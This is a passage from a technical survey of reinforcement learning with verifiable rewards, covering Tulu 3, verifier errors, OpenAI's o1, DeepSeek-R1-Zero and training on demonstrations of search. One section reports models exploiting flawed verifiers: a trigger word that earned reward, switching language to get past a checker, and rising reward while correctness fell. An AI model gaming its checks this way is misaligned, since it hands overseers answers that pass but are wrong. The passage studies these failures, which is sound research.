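*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR that November. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them from GSM8K and MATH and half with instructions that a program could check. A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other response 0. The researchers trained with PPO, though a different algorithm later became popular for RLVR.

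Tülu 3 applied RLVR last, after SFT and a stage of training on pairs of better and worse responses. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K and gained less than a point on MATH. The team tried adding scores from a learned reward model to the verifier's rewards, but the verifier's rewards worked better alone. When they weakened the penalty for drift, the average score across all their tests usually fell, even as the model earned more reward on some of its training tasks.

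### When the verifier is wrong

The studies that Gupta and Joshi review show errors in every type of verifier. Some researchers expected checked answers to end reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) wrote that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also warned that a model might find solutions that pass the check but fail to generalise.

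Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares characters will reject 0.5 if the stored answer is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers accept between 86% and 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions on average, and that almost everything they accept is right. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Suppose a checker rejects one of the four correct attempts at the car question because it says "forty". The group then has three successes, and the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −0.48, the same as the wrong ones. Training therefore discourages a correct solution because of its wording. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected answers in English.

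Test suites more often accept wrong programs, because they can't cover every input. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Formal proofs can also earn undeserved rewards. An audit of five collections of formal problems found, among other faults, statements so badly translated that they were trivially true.

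A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. An attempt at the car question might take two-thirds of the higher speed and get 40. This works whenever one speed is twice the other, but for speeds of 20 and 60 it gives 40 instead of 30. On the original question, GRPO gives this attempt the same +1.73 as a sound one and applies it to every step, including the faulty one. The shortcut would be penalised on questions where the speeds have a different ratio. Multiple-choice questions offer less protection against rewarding bad reasoning. With four options, random guessing gets 4 attempts in 16 right on average, whatever reasoning comes before the guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that questions with only two possible answers left many poor explanations in STaR's training data.

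Random errors do less damage than their frequency suggests. If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

With a at 10% and b at 20%, J is 0.7, so the reward still favours correct answers, but the signal is weaker. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were right, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under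 Imperfect Verifiers*. One makes the reward right on average if both error rates are known, and the other needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers.

A verifier's errors are most dangerous when they are consistent and the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Similarly, demonstrators' random slips did little harm to an inferred reward, but a shared misconception could reverse it.

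The evidence on verifier errors is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same 500 problems after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that many of the problems were already in the Qwen model's pretraining data. Its tolerance of bad rewards may therefore not extend to other models.

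### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed verifier will make a model worse. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the model's true accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 70%, the average reward rises by 30 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 35% to 24%. In general, accuracy falls when the loss from the growing share of errors exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

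Accepted errors can become more common as training continues. The model trains on its own responses, so the more accepted errors it produces, the more they influence the next update. Depending on how the model represents the task, changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely, and can increase them faster than the correct responses. They can also do the opposite and stop the errors from spreading.

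To test this, the researchers trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong before them, so copying it earned full reward. The model first went through SFT on a mix of correct responses, copied hints and responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers deliberately made the exploit easy to find by including it in both the prompts and the SFT data, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

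A developer who watched the reward during that run would have seen steady improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that even a more detailed training record wouldn't, by itself, show whether the accepted responses were correct. Two cases can have the same verifier and starting model, with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so both cases produce the same responses, rewards and updates with the same probabilities. No monitoring program can use that record to tell the cases apart unless it has other information about which answers are correct.

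Checking a sample of accepted responses by other means can reveal errors among them. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted responses and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely. Accuracy on the test prompts reached 95.2%, only two points below the result of auditing every accepted response. The audits relied on perfect knowledge of the right answers, which is easy to have when the task is replacing digits but not when it is writing a long proof or a large program.

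## The shift from 2024 to 2026: o1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later models

By 2021, OpenAI researchers had most of what RLVR requires: thousands of questions with known answers, a model that could attempt them and a program to compare its answers with the known ones. But they trained the model by SFT on solutions written by people, and used the checked answers only to train a second model to judge its attempts. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Four months later, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT.

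### Human-written solutions in GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that many later researchers used. People wrote the problems and their solutions, which are in ordinary English and mostly take two to eight steps. The researchers asked the writers to explain as much of their work as possible but let them use their own styles. After comparing different workers' answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors.

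These were good demonstrations by most standards, but one of the three examples printed in the paper is wrong. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Three people have 3 sodas each, two have 4 each and one has 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The written solution adds an extra 3, gets 25 and concludes that 11 are left. SFT on this example would teach the model that error along with the correct steps. Answer matching would not catch the error either, because the stored reference answer is also 11, so a model that correctly answered 14 would receive no reward.

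A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 reached an accuracy of 20.6% after SFT on the full solutions, compared with 5.2% after training to give only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Alternatively, the largest GPT-3 would probably need at least 100 times as much training data, or some 750,000 written solutions, to reach the same accuracy.

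Training repeatedly on the same solutions also made the model's answers less varied. Its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell.

To get higher accuracy from the same training problems, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each one, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the marks. They called this model a verifier, although it only estimates whether a solution is correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With enough training data, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Beyond 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall, probably because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated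 highly.

In the GSM8K work, the checked answers were not used to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model's training stopped after two passes through the human demonstrations, to keep its attempts varied. Some of the same researchers later worked on changing this with o1. OpenAI lists Cobbe and Kosaraju among o1's foundational contributors, and three of their GSM8K co-authors among its leaders.

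### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 as a model that produces a long chain of thought before it answers. According to the post, large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one isn't working.

By then the best models did so well on GSM8K that it no longer separated them, so OpenAI used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. On the 2024 papers, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 questions on average and o1 solved 11.1, or 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 12.5. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9, so the 2021 idea of training a model to score solutions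 was still useful. The preview version OpenAI released that day solved 45% with a single attempt.

Two charts in OpenAI's post plot o1's accuracy on AIME against computing power, one for training and one for answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the computing scale is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power. The training chart still gave developers a reason to invest, because OpenAI reported steady gains from more reinforcement learning, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that better results would take far more written solutions.

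The post doesn't name the algorithm, describe the training problems, explain how OpenAI calculated the reward or say whether o1 first went through SFT on written chains of thought. The results don't settle how OpenAI trained the model either. The biggest gains came in mathematics, code and science, and people didn't prefer the preview's answers to GPT-4o's on some language tasks. This suggests that checked answers played a large part, but extra reasoning may simply help less with writing, whatever the reward.

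OpenAI's researchers disclosed only a little more at the online event *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (October 2024). When someone asked whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model focused on it, the speakers disputed the premise, citing the model's results in science and law, and did not describe the reward. They did say that for o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, OpenAI had given reasoning data more weight in pretraining before applying the same kind of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was therefore also adjusting what the smaller model learned by imitation.

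In a video about the o1 launch, a member of OpenAI's o1 team says that the obvious way to train a model to reason is to have people write out their thought processes, but that, surprisingly, reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". The quotation comes from an automatic transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, which doesn't identify the speaker. The evidence is thin because the speaker gives no figures, and it is unclear how many human chains of thought OpenAI had collected, how good they were or whether both methods had the same computing power.

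Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, described a related comparison in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics, and colleagues had built several specialised systems to do this. A model trained with the o1 method outscored all of them. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back. Lightman had doubted that a program predicting one token at a time would ever do this. He didn't explain how the earlier systems worked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human demonstrations.

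OpenAI also decided not to show users o1's raw chains of thought. It wanted to be able to monitor them for signs of manipulation, so it could not train them to comply with its policies or please users. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training, and it also cited competitive advantage. Anyone hoping to use o1's reasoning as demonstrations for another model had only summaries and final answers.

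### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, published in January 2025 and later revised, supplied much of the detail that OpenAI had withheld. The run began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped SFT, partly because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model's exploration. Instead, it used a short prompt instructing the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers deliberately recommended no strategy in the prompt, such as checking one's work, so that they could see what emerged without such guidance.

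The R1 project's reasoning problems covered mathematics, code, science and logic. Almost half of the science questions were about chemistry. The logic problems included ciphers, puzzles about who lives in which house, and the game of making 24 from four numbers.

R1-Zero's only rewards were for accuracy and format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to score answers, because it had found that a model can learn to exploit such a network during long training. Retraining the network would also take more computing power and complicate the process. Although DeepSeek wasn't discussing IRL, both objections apply to a reward network inferred from demonstrations.

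Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of many answers brought it to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised paper. The January 2025 version gave a lower final pass@1 score, as the table shows. The o1 column has the figures DeepSeek used for comparison.

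| Test | R1-Zero, January 2025 version | R1-Zero, revised version | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer | 86.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.3% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 63.4% |

R1-Zero roughly matched o1 in mathematics but was well behind in programming. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it followed the instructions in only 47% of prompts on a test of precise instructions. Its training did not reward readability, consistent use of one language, or following instructions.

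DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek presents this as something the model developed by itself, since it wasn't rewarded for length. But one of the largest increases came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy jumped at the same point. An attempt that hit the limit before reaching an answer earned no reward, so the old limit had probably been penalising long attempts that might have succeeded.

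The run shows that a strong base model can reach this level without SFT. DeepSeek did not train the same base model on human demonstrations at the same scale, so the run doesn't show that SFT on human solutions would have produced a worse model.

R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose, but the base model may have learned some of their patterns. DeepSeek attributes much of its results to pretraining. It concludes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, which developers can draw out with hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

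### Kimi k1.5 and the open replications

In the same month, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a technical report on Kimi k1.5, which reached 77.5% on AIME 2024 by a slightly different route. Moonshot began with ordinary SFT, then did a second round on a small set of long chains of thought, produced by prompting a model and checking the results. It then used reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot left out proofs and did not use a second network to predict future rewards. Unlike DeepSeek, it also left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

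Kimi k1.5 and R1-Zero had different base models and training data, so their similar scores can't measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning. But they suggest that skipping it, as DeepSeek did, wasn't essential to reaching those scores. Both developers relied on large-scale reinforcement learning with long responses and answers checked for correctness.

Other researchers soon tried the R1-Zero method on smaller models. TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied it to the number puzzle Countdown. A model with half a billion parameters learned only to guess and stop, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try combinations, check them and try again. Countdown is a narrow task, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning in general, but the project made the basic effect cheap to reproduce.

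The published formula for GRPO was evidently not enough on its own for the harder problems of competition mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model reached only 30% on AIME 2024 when trained with plain GRPO. Several changes brought the score to 50%, including raising the upper limit on how much a token's probability can grow in an update and replacing questions that the model always or never solved.

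The replications also cast doubt on what DeepSeek called R1-Zero's "aha moment". Partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning could produce advanced strategies without explicit instruction.

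In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base and found similar moments of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. Because RLVR can only reinforce what a model already produces, R1-Zero's training could have made an existing behavior more common instead of creating a new one. This fits DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data.

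Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth in answer length to the GRPO formula, which averages over the tokens in each answer. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 8,000, each token in the longer one is penalized an eighth as much, so wrong answers tend to grow. When the researchers removed the division by length, wrong answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. A rising length curve on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more carefully.

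*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) raises similar doubts. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to ten base models from several families and found that longer responses did not always come with more checking or backtracking, although such behaviour did become more common in some small models outside the Qwen family. The doubts are mainly about where self-correction comes from and how to measure it. Accuracy still rose substantially in most of these experiments.

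R1, the more polished model DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, writes its reasoning in a lively first person because DeepSeek chose examples in that style, believing users would find it more engaging. DeepSeek later added a warning to its paper that this style mostly reflects the company's engineering and may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

### Training pipelines since R1

Developers rarely released models trained the way R1-Zero was. R1 went through two rounds of SFT and two of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that passed a check. It then sampled many solutions from the model and kept the correct ones, which made up about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples in the second round of SFT. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came largely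 from data DeepSeek had already prepared for another model.

Most of those 600,000 demonstrations were included only because they had passed a verifier's check. For some questions that simple rules couldn't mark, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge the model's answer against the reference answer. The last round of reinforcement learning combined problems with checkable answers and general requests, for which two learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek had trained these reward models on ranked responses, so they belong with human-comparison methods rather than IRL.

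DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the verifier, a project's test suite, takes a long time to run and slows every update. R1 improved only modestly over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks.

The table compares R1 with three later models, using their developers' technical reports. Qwen3 comes from Alibaba, and Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data.

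| Model | Who or what wrote the reasoning demonstrations | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | R1-Zero and an intermediate version of R1, with editing by people and DeepSeek-V3 | Answer matching and tests for reasoning; learned reward models for general requests |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | Mainly QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model | Checked answers for reasoning; rules and model-based scores for general tasks |
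| Olmo 3 Think, November 2025 | Other reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Checked mathematics, code and instructions; a judge model for open-ended chat |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Specialist models that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards for reasoning; a model applying written criteria for general tasks |

All four pipelines still train on demonstrations token by token, but none infers a reward from expert solutions. The main change since GSM8K is that other models, which had themselves learned from checked answers, now write most of the reasoning in the demonstrations. People have moved towards collecting questions, building verifiers, editing a small number of examples and judging responses to open-ended requests.

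The order of training stages can make reinforcement learning look more or less important than it is. Pretraining and cold-start demonstrations had brought Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model to 70.1% on AIME 2024 before its reasoning-focused reinforcement learning began. That stage used 3,995 problems with checkable answers and raised the score to 85.1% in 170 steps. The 15-point gain leaves out the contribution of earlier reinforcement learning, which had trained the model that wrote most of the demonstrations.

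## Written solutions leave out the search that produced them

Mathematicians often spend far longer on failed attempts than on the proof they publish, and they leave those attempts out because readers don't need them. The published proof may be close to ideal as an explanation, but it is a poor guide to finding proofs. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this as a reason to doubt SFT on human solutions, which "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps". Other researchers have tested the idea by comparing training data with and without the search.

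### A proof that begins at the end

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, make the argument in full. On easy problems, they say, the written solution matches the process that produced it. Someone doing a school algebra exercise goes through roughly the steps that a textbook prints. On hard problems the two come apart, and the process looks more like this:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

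Here q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the written steps and a is the answer. The z terms are earlier thoughts that the solution omits, such as experiments and dead ends. Xiang and colleagues call this hidden sequence Meta Chain-of-Thought, meaning the reasoning that leads to a chain of thought.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. It turns clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. The question is whether some starting line will use every point as a pivot infinitely often.

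The solution is a few sentences long and uses no advanced theory. It starts with a line that has about half of the other points on each side, and this split stays the same as the line turns. Every other point also lies on a line that splits the points this way. When the turning line becomes parallel to that line, the two must coincide, so the turning line reaches every point.

Only a handful of the 600 or more contestants solved the problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools that failed, such as the convex hull (the outline around the points), while those who succeeded experimented a lot with the geometry. The solution is easy to find online, but there is little discussion of why the popular approaches fail.

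SFT on this solution trains a model to write "start with a line that has about half of the other points on each side" straight after the question. The reason for that choice becomes clear only several sentences later. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, but to choose this opening itself, it would have to complete most of the search before writing a word. It can memorise the opening instead, which won't help it solve unfamiliar problems.

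Xiang and colleagues find some support for this in the length of models' answers to HARP, a set of competition problems sorted by difficulty. Most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. The o1 models did the same on the easiest problems but wrote far more on harder ones, where their lead in accuracy was generally larger. One would expect this pattern if the other models had learned the form of published solutions. The evidence is indirect, because training can also lengthen answers without improving them, as the GRPO formula did in some experiments.

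### Two styles of answer

An invented example shows what the omission does to each training signal. Suppose that an answer to a hard problem can be polished, going straight from the question to the result, or searching, with false starts and checks left in. People write the polished form 90% of the time. If the reference model gives the two forms equal probability, reward inference favours the polished form by

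β ln(0.9 / 0.1) = β ln 9 ≈ 2.2β.

Suppose also that the model gets the right answer 10% of the time when it writes in the polished form and 50% of the time when it searches. These rates are invented too, but there is a reason to expect a gap. People usually finish searching before they write a polished solution, while a model that copies the form starts writing without having done that search.

In every 100 attempts, a model that copies the human proportions makes 90 polished ones, of which 9 are correct, and 10 searching ones, of which 5 are correct, so its accuracy is 14%. Under GRPO, the average advantage is about −0.12 for a polished attempt and +1.04 for a searching one. Training on checked answers therefore moves the model towards searching, even though most of its correct answers came from polished attempts.

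| Training signal | Polished answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, or the inferred reward with the same β | 90% | 14% |
| Inferred reward, with the penalty cut to one-fifth of β | 99.998% | 10% |
| Checked answers, after long training | close to 0% | close to 50% |

The demonstrators in this example make no mistakes, unlike those who shared a misconception about average speed. They come close to maximising a reward for clear explanation, and reward inference correctly recovers their preference for polished solutions. But the developer wants a model that finds answers. Hiring better mathematicians wouldn't help if they also polished their solutions.

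If models succeeded just as often without writing out a search, copying polished solutions would do no harm.

### Training on dead ends

Gandhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in *Stream of Search*. They trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on the same 500,000 four-number Countdown problems, one using only an optimal solution to each problem and the other using transcripts of searches.

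One example problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The optimal solution has three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The search transcript lists five possible first steps and then five ways to continue from each. It then returns to one of these positions, which has 30 and 12 left, and subtracts 12 from 30 to get 18.

Twelve simple search programs produced the transcripts, only 57% of which reached the target. The model trained on these transcripts therefore saw 285,000 correct solutions, while the model trained on optimal solutions saw 500,000. Both received the same number of updates. On problems with new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.3% and the optimal-solution model solved 25.7%.

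The comparison gives the search model more chances. It can write up to 4,096 tokens and gets credit if a correct path appears anywhere in them, while the other model effectively makes one guess. If that model had the same 25.7% chance on every problem and its guesses were independent, three guesses would solve 59%. The true figure would be lower because some problems are harder than others, but part of the search model's lead surely comes from trying more combinations. Still, a search is meant to do that, and the optimal solutions contained no examples of it.

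Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further by rewarding correct answers, which raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 search programs had solved. In similar experiments, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that a model trained on depth-first searches, which follow one line of attempts as far as it goes before trying another, departed from that pattern after GRPO. Both models learned a way of searching from the transcripts that later training could change.

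### Deleting the search from a demonstration

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger model on competition mathematics, which requires more than trying combinations of four numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model. Each response had a long section of thoughts, with doubts and changes of approach, followed by a tidy solution. They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

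| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered responses | 66.3% |
| Responses that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Thoughts put in random order | 56.1% |
| Thoughts deleted, tidy solution kept | 49.5% |
| Thoughts replaced with ones from other problems | 44.5% |

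Deleting the thoughts from the responses comes closest to testing the omitted-search argument, because it removes only the search and keeps the author, problems and final solutions the same. Training on the final solutions alone left the model 7 points worse than it was before training and 17 points worse than a model trained on the full responses.

Response length alone can't account for the results, although models trained on fewer thoughts also write less and so have less computation to work with. Models trained on shuffled thoughts wrote long responses with frequent reconsideration and still lost the whole benefit of the training. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

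Li and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. This lowered its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on the long responses raised it to 89.2%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with the short solutions and rose to 40.0% with the long ones. The model trained on long responses used about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 690 for the model trained on short solutions.

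The short solutions may have been worse in other ways too. One short answer printed in the paper concerns the number of integers n for which

√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. It concludes that n must be above 1,000 and also at most 100, notices the contradiction, drops the first condition and answers 100. The correct answer is 901: n can be 1 or any integer from 100 to 999. A writer who went back to check the signs would have found the mistake, but a dataset with many such errors would be a poor one in any style.

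The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that score. It is safer to conclude that wrong answers and many wrong digits hurt performance far less than removing or scrambling the search.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports similar results. Training only on flawed reasoning worked nearly as well as training on the usual correct examples, and models improved substantially even when they could already solve every training problem. These models had evidently learned a way of working rather than new facts.

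What they learn is less clear. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) found that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they inserted thoughts from other problems. If irrelevant steps can be as useful as relevant ones, some of the benefit attributed to demonstrated search may come from something else in the longer text.

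### Habits that reinforcement learning can strengthen

RLVR can only reinforce what a model already does, so it doesn't automatically supply the search that written solutions omit. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

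The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning began, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test whether these habits explained Qwen's better results after reinforcement learning, the researchers first gave Llama a little supervised fine-tuning on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been asked to write using the same habits. Llama then matched or beat Qwen after the same reinforcement learning.

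Two control experiments replaced the reasoning with an empty chain of thought or with meaningless placeholders of the same length. Llama then reached only 30–35%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Llama did as well with demonstrations that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers as it did with correct ones. The demonstrations only had to get the model to search, since the later training rewarded correct answers. When Llama had learned all four habits, the later training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

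A model pretrained only on polished solutions would rarely search. If the model in the two-styles example searched in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups of 16 attempts would include a successful search.

Human writing does include some of the search. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent but present. They selected documents that contained the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. It improved little when the same amount of rewritten text lacked the habits.

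### Where demonstrations of search come from

These experiments suggest that the problem was the demonstrations developers had, rather than learning from demonstrations. The same SFT procedure made a model worse when the solutions were tidy and better when they included the search.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models and Countdown. Countdown suits the argument unusually well because it requires a lot of trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge, and a wrong path soon becomes obvious. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to depend on the task, and leave open which ones would matter in programming or creative writing.

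Li and colleagues extend the result to a 32-billion-parameter model and to harder mathematics. Of the eight models they fine-tuned on long responses, seven improved noticeably, though some gained far less than others. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts at each, improved only marginally on them. Demonstrations of search seem to help a model use knowledge it already has, and may do little for a model that lacks it.

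Developers could have fixed this omission without RLVR if demonstrations of search were easy to obtain. One way to get them is to record people as they work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 participants speak their thoughts while playing the game of making 24. Earlier studies stayed small because transcribing and annotating recordings takes so much labour, so the researchers automated both. Their study shows that human search can be recorded in quantity for a short puzzle, but a hard proof may take days, and much of the thinking behind it is never spoken aloud.

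A computer can generate searches for Countdown because the possible moves are easy to list. This isn't true of most problems, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge in *Stream of Search* that a suitable search program may not exist. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) starts from an optimal solution and builds a search around it. The method takes a failed search, inserts the next correct step where the search went wrong and has the model continue from there. It therefore needs a known solution and a search that divides into clear steps.

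Soon after OpenAI announced o1, researchers tried to produce such demonstrations for ordinary mathematics. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) proposed "journey learning", or SFT on the whole exploration, including mistakes and corrections. The team used a search algorithm to explore different solution steps, chose paths that went wrong before reaching the answer, and had language models write the missing reflections. A month later, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) recommended distillation from an existing reasoning model as a cheaper and more reliable source.

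*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compared demonstrations synthesised from scratch with examples from DeepSeek-R1. The synthetic demonstrations made the model's answers longer but did little for its accuracy, while about 50,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples improved it consistently. With reinforcement learning, the model that started from synthetic demonstrations could reach similar results, but it needed more training steps. The researchers blame the quality of the synthetic text.

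The best source of demonstrated search was thus models that had learned from checked answers. The omission of search from published solutions is therefore a good explanation for why developers stopped relying on them, but a weaker one for why they never adopted reward inference. A reward inferred from R1's responses would not necessarily favour polished solutions. But anyone who had those responses was already benefiting from a verifier and could use one directly.

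## The ceiling set by the demonstrator, and the cost of more demonstrations

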